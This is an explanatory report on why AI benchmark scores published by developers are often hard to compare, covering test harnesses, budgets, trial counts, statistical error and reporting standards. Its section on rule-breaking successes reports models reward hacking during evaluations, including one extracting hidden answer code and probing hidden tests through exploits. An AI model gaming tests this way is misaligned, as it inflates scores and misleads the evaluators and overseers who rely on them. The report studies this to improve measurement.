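# Comparability of the AI capability evaluation results that developers report

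## What makes two evaluation results comparable?

An AI capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, such as repair software, answer chemistry questions or operate a computer. Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes the model's benchmark scores in a table beside those of its earlier models and rival models. Customers use these tables to choose a product, and regulators, researchers and journalists use them to judge what the newest systems can do. Most of these readers are outside parties, meaning that they rely on a developer's result without having run the test, so they have only the published score and what the developer wrote about it.

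The difference between two scores in the same table is meaningful only if the tests were alike in the ways that matter and the difference is larger than chance alone would produce.

### The parts of a score

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. A table in the announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports that the model scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific tasks done at a computer's command line. The table also lists scores of 24.7% for the model's predecessor, Fable 5, and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

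A score such as 52.6% depends on more than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog guide from December 2025, describes a score as the output of a function with four inputs: the model, its settings, the software around it and the scoring. A finer breakdown has six parts: model version, items, harness, budget, number of trials and scoring rule.

Even the model version needs to be specified carefully. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5.1 with strict safeguards and Mythos 5.1 with looser ones for vetted users. It tested Fable with the safeguards on, and when they were triggered, an older model usually finished the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%.

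A benchmark can keep its name while its items change. The makers of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, released altered task files in August 2026. Anthropic re-ran two of its own older models on the new files and showed no competitors' scores, saying that earlier published results were no longer directly comparable.

The harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the loop that keeps the model working. For tasks that take many steps, a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and its harness together as the system being tested, because the harness contributes substantially to performance.

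Budget means the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time, attempts or money that a system may use on a task. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and Anthropic plots a separate Terminal-Bench-Science score for each. The highest setting does not always give the best score. In June 2026, two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's best setting on one benchmark from "max" to "high", so anyone who had copied the original setting would have run a different test.

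A trial is one complete run of a system on an item. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science uses three per task.

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else on the list. On OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring. The rule also matters when a system gets several attempts. Pass@k requires at least one success in k attempts, while pass^k usually requires success in all k. If a system solves an item in 70% of independent attempts, its chance of passing with three attempts is 97% under pass@k and 34% under pass^k.

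Anthropic compared its set-up with that of the public leaderboard, which runs models in the company's Claude Code harness. The leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 30.0% and Fable 5 at 21.4%, while Anthropic's own runs gave 29.0% and 24.7%. Anthropic described the differences as within noise. These results are decent evidence that the two set-ups are similar, but the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the check could miss a difference of several points. Test conditions often differ much more between developers than between these two set-ups.

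### Who publishes scores, and who relies on them

The practice of releasing a model with a document of its test results goes back to a 2018 paper by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed a one- to two-page "model card", based partly on the electronics industry's datasheets. The card would state who built the model, what it was for, which data and metrics the developer had used to test it, and how results differed between groups of people, for instance by age or skin type. The paper included example cards for two models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected toxic comments.

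Mitchell and colleagues expected that if model cards became standard, users could compare models in a well-informed way. Developers use the template to report which test data and metrics they chose, but it does not require different developers to choose the same ones.

The original guidance also predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests, as *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, points out. Developers now issue much longer documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in it in-house, and generally took the figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. A single row of a results table can therefore hold numbers from several laboratories, each with its own harness and budget.

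An evaluation is first-party if the model's developer runs it and third-party if anyone else does. Some third parties operate leaderboards. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs its own set of ten evaluations on many companies' models, and one full run with Fable 5 cost $9,940, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Others test models before release, as the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design did with Anthropic's November models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

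Third-party testers may know less than the developer about what they are testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the attempts to test Fable 5 in June 2026, reported that professional testers could not readily tell whether the new model or a weaker one was answering under the same name.

Two parties rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

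*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and engineers who build models into products among the users of evaluation reports. Journalists also use these reports. In September, R&D World reported Anthropic's Terminal-Bench-Science figures, including the standard error, alongside Artificial Analysis's finding that Fable 5.1 at maximum effort used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as its predecessor.

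### Documented, reproducible, comparable, valid

"Documented", "reproducible", "comparable" and "valid" mean different things, though people often treat them as one when they praise or dismiss scores. A result is documented if its publisher has written down how the test was run. It is reproducible if someone else can rerun the test and get about the same score. Two results are comparable if no difference in test conditions could explain the gap between them, so that the gap reflects the systems. A result is valid to the degree that it reflects the construct, which is the ability the test aims to measure.

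Suppose company A reports that its model answers 70% of 500 chemistry questions correctly. It publishes the model version, the prompts, the token limit and the scoring rule, but keeps the questions secret and later withdraws the model. Nobody outside the company can then repeat the result, even though it is thoroughly documented.

Two results can be reproducible without being comparable. Suppose Company A reports that its model scored 70% on a public set of questions, and Company B reports that its model scored 74% on the same set. Both models are still on sale, and outsiders who follow each company's instructions get about the same scores. But B allowed its model to search the web and A did not, so the four-point gap combines any difference in model quality with the effect of web search.

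B then runs its model again without search, using A's prompts, limits and scoring, and still gets 74%. The results are now comparable. But if the questions call for textbook facts, the comparison, though valid, doesn't show which model can plan a synthesis in a laboratory. *Validity*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, makes the general point that a score concerns particular items, which hardly anyone cares about for their own sake. Studies of construct validity examine how far a benchmark supports claims that go beyond its items.

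The four properties do not strictly build on one another. Two badly documented results might happen to come from identical tests, though an outside party could not know it. Comparability also differs from the other properties because it belongs to a pair of results. A's 70% may be comparable with B's second result but not with B's first, so whether a score is comparable depends on the other score and the purpose of the comparison. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), says that scoring should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.

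In practice, most published results omit settings that someone else would need to re-run the evaluation, which is a more basic problem than validity. Reuel and colleagues checked for a minimal set of these settings, such as the limit on output tokens, and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose all of this has been settled for A and B, and they score 70% and 74% on the same 500 questions. B's lead may still be due to chance. The 500 questions are a sample of all the chemistry questions the test's makers could have written, and A might have done better on another 500 of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard treatment. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number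 of questions. The standard error here is about 2.0 points for each system.

The standard error of the gap between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is about 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1.6 to 9.6 points, so B could be well ahead or A could be slightly better.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams. They came from the same one, and that is useful information. As Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains, a candidate who scores 60% on last year's exam may have had easier questions than one who scores 50% on this year's, an excuse that disappears when both sit the same paper. A paired comparison looks at each item in turn. Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, do not separate them, and the uncertainty depends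 mainly on how many items only one of them solved. The same 70% and 74% can hide quite different patterns:

| Items only A solved | Items only B solved | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 111 | 2.8 points | −1.6 to 9.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 2.0 points | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.3 points | 1.5 to 6.5 |

The top row applies if A's successes are unrelated to B's. Real models tend to fail the same items, so the lower rows are more typical. Readers can't tell from the headline scores which row applies, because that requires the item-by-item results of both systems. An ordinary standard error is a poor substitute for those results, since on right-or-wrong items a reader can already calculate it from the score and the number of items.

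The other source of random variation is the model, which may answer the same question differently on each run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In Miller's formula, the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) is (V + R/K)/n, where V is the variation in difficulty between items, R is the variation between runs on the same item, K is the number of trials per item, and n is the number of items. Running more trials per item reduces R/K but not V, so it cannot bring the variance below V/n.

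In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, so V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. For 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 points with one trial per item and 1.6 points with four, and more trials cannot bring it below 1.3. Four trials of 500 items take 2,000 runs, and using those runs on 2,000 different items would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points.

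More trials are often worth the money, particularly in paired comparisons. Wang found across many benchmarks that once the items are paired, most of the remaining variation usually comes from differences between runs. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 items, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. Pairing the items and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

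How much the choice of items matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about only these 500 questions has no error from sampling items, so repeated trials can settle it. Readers usually want the wider claim, which is harder to support. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, reports that some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

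The simple formula can also make a result look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the items are independent. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 items, but these are 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this overlap using real results, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

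With standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, a gap on Terminal-Bench-Science has to reach roughly 10 to 12 points before an unpaired comparison can rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Fable 5.1's lead of almost 24 points over Opus 5 is well above that threshold, while Fable 5's lead of 2.3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported new scores on the same benchmark of 74.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the standard errors are still about as large, that 6.5-point lead could also be due to chance. The new Anthropic score is for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, whereas September's 52.6% was for Fable, so even the difference between Anthropic's own scores does not measure only its progress between the two releases.

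## Why can the same benchmark score mean different things at different companies?

For about a year and a half, companies that released a leading AI model usually reported its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500 of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the human fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of tests the model cannot see. One set checks that the change solves the problem, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

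The companies ran the test in different ways, even though its public tasks and automatic marking should have made their scores about as comparable as any in the field. Anthropic changed its method with nearly every release. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For the Claude 4 models, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched off reasoning, the working-out that a model writes before it answers. It apparently kept that set-up for Opus 4.5, whose score was an average over 5 trials. For Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Opus 4.7, it went back to 5 trials, with reasoning at maximum effort.

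Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used 477 tasks and averaged four trials. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3, apparently on the full set, and gave the model a command line, file operations and a tool for submitting its answer. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 because it had flawed tests and because models had seen tasks in training. These problems would distort the scores even if every company had run the benchmark identically.

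### Missing tasks and repeated trials

On OpenAI's 477 tasks, a score of 70% means that the model solved about 334. Its score on the full 500-task benchmark could have been anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted tasks it would have solved. On Anthropic's 489 tasks, 70% means about 342 solved, and the full score could have been anywhere from 68.4% to 70.6%. The width of the range always equals the share of tasks left out, which is 4.6 points for OpenAI and 2.2 for Anthropic.

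Two companies could both report 70%, one on 477 of a benchmark's tasks and the other on 489. On the full benchmark, the first company's model could score anywhere from 3.8 points below the second's to 3.0 points above it.

These extremes are unlikely. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the missing tasks in its o3 and o4-mini tests to "infrastructure challenges". Tasks that fail to run on a company's computers need not be especially hard or easy for a model. If the model would have solved half of the missing 23, its score on the full set would be 69.1%, less than a point below the reported one. That difference is still not negligible, since the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only about a point a month, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months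 before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. Companies could remove the problem by publishing results for each task, which would let readers compare the two models on the at least 466 tasks that both had attempted.

Averaging over more trials makes a score steadier but does not push it up or down. In Miller's example from the previous section, differences between runs contribute a standard error of 1.8 points to a single trial of 500 items. Four trials reduce this to 0.9 points, five to 0.8, ten to 0.6 and 25 to 0.4. Anthropic's move from 5 to 25 trials took 10,000 extra runs and would have reduced this error by about 0.4 points. For a reader comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, the switch from no reasoning to reasoning is a much bigger concern than the number of trials.

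The number of trials becomes a problem if a developer reports the best trial instead of the average. With the same run-to-run variation, the best of five trials would typically be about two points above the model's true average, which is two months of progress at the benchmark's late pace. The same kind of bias arises if a developer looks at the first few results before deciding how many more trials to run.

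### Voting, tools and access to the answer

Majority voting, unlike averaging, changes what the score measures. The model answers each question many times, and only its most common answer counts. OpenAI used this method on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It used 64 attempts per question for o1 and 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently stopped using voting and had added tools.

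Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. Taking the most common answer from 8 attempts raises its chance of being marked correct from 60% to 71%, if a coin toss settles ties, and using 64 attempts raises it to about 95%. If the two percentages are reversed, voting lowers the chance from 40% to 29% with 8 attempts and to about 5% with 64. Voting helps most when a model's mistakes are scattered across many different answers, because the right answer can then win with much less than half of the votes. A reader therefore can't convert a 64-vote score to an 8-vote score by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the difference depends on how each model's errors cluster.

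Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't require an answer key, so a customer could use it on a real problem, but they would have to pay for 64 answers to get one.

Tools also change what a benchmark tests. If a problem asks how many whole numbers have some property, a human contestant needs a mathematical argument, but a model that can run code may be able to check every case and get the same mark. OpenAI warned readers of its GPT-5 results not to compare AIME scores with tools directly to scores without them. Between its headline results for o3 and GPT-5, it changed the model, stopped using voting and added tools. Dropping the vote would tend to lower the score, while adding tools would tend to raise it. The difference between the two scores is therefore a poor measure of how much better GPT-5 is at mathematics.

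On SWE-bench Verified, the most important question about tools is whether they let the model find the answer. The tasks come from public projects whose maintainers fixed the problems years ago, and the fixes are on the internet and in the projects' later histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI's own tests allow no network access and no project history from after the date of the problem report. If a developer left either route open, its model could look up the fixes, and its score could look the same as one achieved without access to them.

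### Harness, settings and budget

Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified with three different harnesses. The Decoder reports that the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi's by up to 15. Both differences are much larger than the six points that the best score gained in the benchmark's last half-year, and larger than any change that omitting 23 tasks could cause. The harness is therefore the most important thing for a reader to know about how a company ran SWE-bench Verified.

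Harnesses have such large effects because a system has many chances to go wrong during a long task. One harness may retry a failed command where another stops. Some use compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working without losing important details. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The model did better when the harness used compaction, and the improvement came on tasks that needed many steps. A tester using a harness without compaction would have measured lower performance, even with correct scoring.

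Even tests without a complicated harness depend on settings that few readers would think to ask about. Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they worded prompts differently and used different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, depending on the configuration.

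The company that hosts the model can matter even more. Epoch AI sent the same questions to GLM-4.6, an open model that many firms offer, through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% through some and less than 40% through others, mostly because of faults such as cut-off answers and lower token limits than advertised. This is a particular danger when a developer compares its own model, run on its own servers, with an open rival run through whichever provider is convenient.

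The reasoning setting sometimes changes a score only slightly. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI gave two scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on SWE-bench Verified, 76.5% at "high" and 77.9% at the new "xhigh" setting, a difference of about seven tasks out of 500. But these are neighbouring settings near the top of the range, so they are a poor guide to what happened when Anthropic switched reasoning off altogether.

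A larger token budget can have a much greater effect on long tasks. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI does not specify whether 59% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. A system that started at 30% would reach about 48% if the increase is relative, and 89% if it is in percentage points. Performance improved in either case, but the figure is not a sound basis for adjusting other scores.

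A larger token budget also helps some models more than others. On AISI's private cyber tasks, newer models' success rates kept improving at high budgets, while older models gained less. A low limit for all models would therefore make the gap between newer and older ones look smaller than it is. If one company stops its runs at 10 million tokens and another at 100 million, a reader cannot correct for the difference without knowing how each model's success rate changes with the budget.

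OpenAI recommends treating a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If one system solves 60% of tasks at $10 an attempt and another solves 40% at $2, the first scores higher but costs about $17 per success, compared with $5 for the second.

A model can change while its name stays the same. In later tests, AISI used a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview than it had reported on before. This version completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. On the other range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance as the reason for that difference.

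### Successes that break the rules

A model can also pass a task without doing the work the task is meant to test, for example by finding the hidden answer or exploiting a bug in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Evaluators must decide whether such a pass counts, and on some tests this decision changes the result more than the harness or the budget does.

The clearest evidence comes from METR, which reports a model's results as a 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half of the time. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, that point depends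 heavily on the longest tasks, so a few disputed successes on those tasks can change the horizon a lot.

METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. The model, tasks, harness and budget were the same in both calculations.

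The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its release in June 2026. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) published three estimates:

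| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Two careful organisations could publish horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20 from identical runs. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Each way of scoring cheating attempts has a weakness. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Discarding them avoids that assumption, but here it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a skill that the test was not meant to measure.

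The score also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs in its records, and several people then review them. Under METR's standard rule, a detected cheating attempt can only lower the score. A developer that applied the same rule but searched less thoroughly would report a higher score for the same model, and its stated method would look identical. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness also influences this part of the score.

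### Tables that combine several testers

The differences described so far all come together in the tables that companies publish with new models. Google is unusually open about where its numbers come from. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, lists the source for each benchmark. By default, the scores for other companies' models are those companies' own reported numbers, but there are many exceptions:

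| Benchmark | Who produced the Gemini scores | Who produced the rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Google | The rival companies |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Google | A public leaderboard |
| Toolathlon (use of software tools) | The benchmark's makers | The rival companies |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | Google | Google for Claude Opus 4.7, the companies for others |
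| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCR v2 (long documents) | Google | Google |

Some rows are more reliable comparisons than others. GDPval-AA and MRCR v2 each had one tester for every model. The Terminal-Bench row had two, but Google limited it to results from the benchmark's default harness, which removes the largest known source of differences. The SWE-Bench Pro row is the weakest of the six. OpenAI has since judged about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, to be broken. Google also averaged five runs of its own model in an internal version of its Antigravity harness, which outsiders cannot use, and compared the result with numbers that other companies had produced with their own methods. It otherwise followed the benchmark's official procedure. Given what Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of several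 points in the SWE-Bench Pro row could come entirely from differences between harnesses.

The scores in a single row of a results table sometimes come from three different testers. In March, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave results on GPQA Diamond, the test on which a change in configuration alone had raised one model's score from 74% to 80%. Google tested the Gemini models itself, took the scores for Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 4.5 Haiku from Artificial Analysis, and, by its default rule, took the score for GPT-5 mini from OpenAI.

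Scores can be hard to compare even when one company tests every model in a row of results. Google ran every model itself on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and found that Claude 4.5 Haiku repeatedly declined to answer, saying it had no reliable information. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the model scores the same for declining as for a confident error, so the score depends on both what it knows and how willing it is to guess. Google disclosed the refusals, so readers at least know to interpret that row with caution.

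### Why developers change their methods

Some changes have practical causes, as with the 23 tasks that OpenAI could not run. The weeks before a launch are hectic, and test infrastructure often breaks. If a company plans ten trials and three fail, it may report an average over five good ones rather than delay an otherwise finished product. METR, which has no product to launch, says that its roughly one thousand runs should in theory take about a day, but that restarts, task repairs and the review for reward hacking stretch an evaluation to at least one or two weeks.

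Developers also have a better reason to choose their own test conditions. They train models to work with particular tools, and a model may do badly in a harness it has never seen. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only for coding in Codex, its own coding harness, or in similar environments. A score from an unfamiliar harness could understate what customers would get from such a model. For this reason, OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once. The argument is reasonable, but each company can also use it to justify choosing the conditions that suit it best. Evaluators disagree about whether set-ups should be identical.

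Testers who change their method can still compare new models with earlier ones if they run the earlier models again. METR did this when it enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. Companies can do the same for their own older models, but repeating rivals' tests is expensive. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues mention that testing several of the agents on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars. They also say it has become harder to tell which component of an agent caused a change in its performance. Finding out by experiment quickly gets expensive, because testing every combination of just five conditions with two options each takes 32 full runs of the benchmark.

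## Do reporting standards make results interpretable to outsiders?

A reporting standard lists the details that should accompany a published result, such as the prompts, the token limit and the number of trials. Some standards also include a way to grade how many of those details a developer has supplied. Reporting standards cover how to describe a test, whereas guidance such as NIST's draft AI 800-2 also covers how to run one.

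Researchers have used two such standards to audit published results. STREAM covers a narrow class of safety tests, and people apply it by reading a developer's report closely. Evaluation Cards covers almost any benchmark for language models, and software applies it to a database of about 100,000 results. Both audits found that outsiders usually lack details needed to repeat a test, but the larger audit probably overstates how little developers publish. Many scores would be impossible to compare even with complete documentation.

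### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer's report should contain |
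|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, methods used to draw out the model's best performance |
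| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or a reason for their absence and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk, evidence that would have changed them, expected improvement, time for review, internal disagreements |

The 28 criteria cannot all apply to the same report. Three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if another AI model does, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Three baseline criteria apply if the report gives human scores, and two different ones apply if it doesn't. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a test with one kind of grader.

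Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list of details for full credit. An assessor awards one point if the report supplies the minimum and all or most of the other details, half a point if it supplies only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report that gives a score of 47% with no measure of uncertainty gets nothing on the uncertainty criterion. It gets half a point if it adds a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 53%, and a full point if it also says that the model took the test ten times.

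The criterion on elicitation methods matters most for comparing results between companies. To meet the minimum, a report must list how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers (for instance, by taking the best of several), and which tools and harness they gave it. For full credit, it must also state the limits on tokens or time and settings such as temperature, and explain how the testers designed their prompts.

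The assessor looks only at the developer's report, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts but the report does not repeat them, the report gets no credit for them. Developers may withhold hazardous details without losing points if they share those details with an independent body and the report includes that body's statement about them.

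A STREAM grade measures only reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws. The standard is still demanding, because McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

### What three companies disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

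| Report | Criteria met at least in part | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on long-form biorisk questions | Human scores on a virology test, changes to the protocol test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test, thresholds for individual benchmarks | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test, an example from a private bioweapons test |
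| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

A report that matched the best of the three developers on each criterion would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including 8 in full. Much of the missing information would have been easy to provide. Google could have taken human scores from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have labelled their confidence intervals as Google did.

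None of the reports met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. None gave an example question or an adequate list of elicitation methods, or said what evidence would have changed the company's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's private bioweapons test shows why an example matters. Readers learned that it had 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of weaponisation, but they could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which greatly affects what a high score means.

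Leaving out human scores changed how Gemini's results looked. Google's chart showed that the model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the chart showed that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The new chart still needs careful reading, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

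That test is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and all three companies used some version of it. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

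OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. With more disclosure, OpenAI could have warned readers that scores on the easier version might be near the ceiling. But it could not have reported the nine-point gap from the 59% result alone, because finding the gap took another test.

Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so typical practice in early 2025 was probably worse. Reed and both co-authors had also helped to write STREAM, and other assessors might have graded the same text differently. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison cannot show whether the standard has changed what companies disclose.

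### How Evaluation Cards reads a score

Applying STREAM to a report takes hours of expert reading. Evaluation Cards, which Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, instead combines results from leaderboards, papers, company documents and test logs on a public website. Its data come from a repository with a shared format, which *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each record lists who ran a test, the model and the settings, and it can include the model's answer to every item. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a related form with 27 questions about a benchmark itself, including who made it, what it measures and how it might fail.

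Evaluation Cards first works out what a score refers to. It gives each score a path with up to five levels:

- family: a group of related benchmarks, such as MATH;
- composite: a collection that someone publishes together, such as the one run by Artificial Analysis;
- benchmark: a particular set of items with a scoring method, such as MATH-500;
- split: a part of the benchmark, such as its advanced problems;
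- metric: the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

Two companies may both report a score on "MATH" when one used the whole benchmark and the other used only the advanced problems. The paths would differ at the fourth level, so the site would not treat the scores as measurements of the same thing. The path also distinguishes averages from the scores they combine. For example, one record from HELM, a benchmark collection run at Stanford, contains GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks and their average. The site places the five scores beside other testers' scores on the same benchmarks but leaves the average out of such comparisons.

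The site then computes four signals. The reproducibility signal warns readers if a record lacks the temperature or the limit on output tokens. For tests of agents, which work through many steps with tools, the record must also include the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. The completeness signal is the average share of 28 fields that are filled in. Most of these fields describe the benchmark, including its purpose, scoring rules and known weaknesses. The provenance signal shows whether the developer, a third party or the two together produced the score, and whether anyone else has reported one.

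The comparability signal looks for disagreement. Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 100. The site raises a flag if scores for the same model on the same path differ by more than five points, either between set-ups used by one tester or between testers. More generally, the rule is

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05.

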